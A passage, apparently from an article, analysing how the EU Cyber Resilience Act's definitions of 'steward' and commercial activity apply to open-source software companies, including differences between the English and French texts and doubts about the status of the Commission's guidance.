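Fermigier doubts that the act permits this. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude any company that sells software. The French text has "other than *the* manufacturer", which would let a company be the manufacturer of one product and the steward of another, but not both for the same product. All 24 language versions have equal force, so the arrangement rests on guidance that isn't binding and that the Commission can revise. It is also unclear whether the guidance has been formally adopted.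 Orrick describes it as adopted in July, but cyberresilienceact.eu says formal adoption must wait for the translations.

If the start-up had no paid edition and was funded entirely by investors, it might have even fewer duties. Under the act, how a project's development was funded doesn't determine whether it is commercial. The guidance adds that selling optional support separately doesn't make the package commercial either. But an intention to make money from the software can count, for example if the free package exists to bring customers to another service. Investors normally expect a company to earn money eventually, so a regulator could argue that the start-up intended to make money from the software from the start. The company could reply that it hadn't yet decided how to charge, and by then its package might already be installed on millions of machines.
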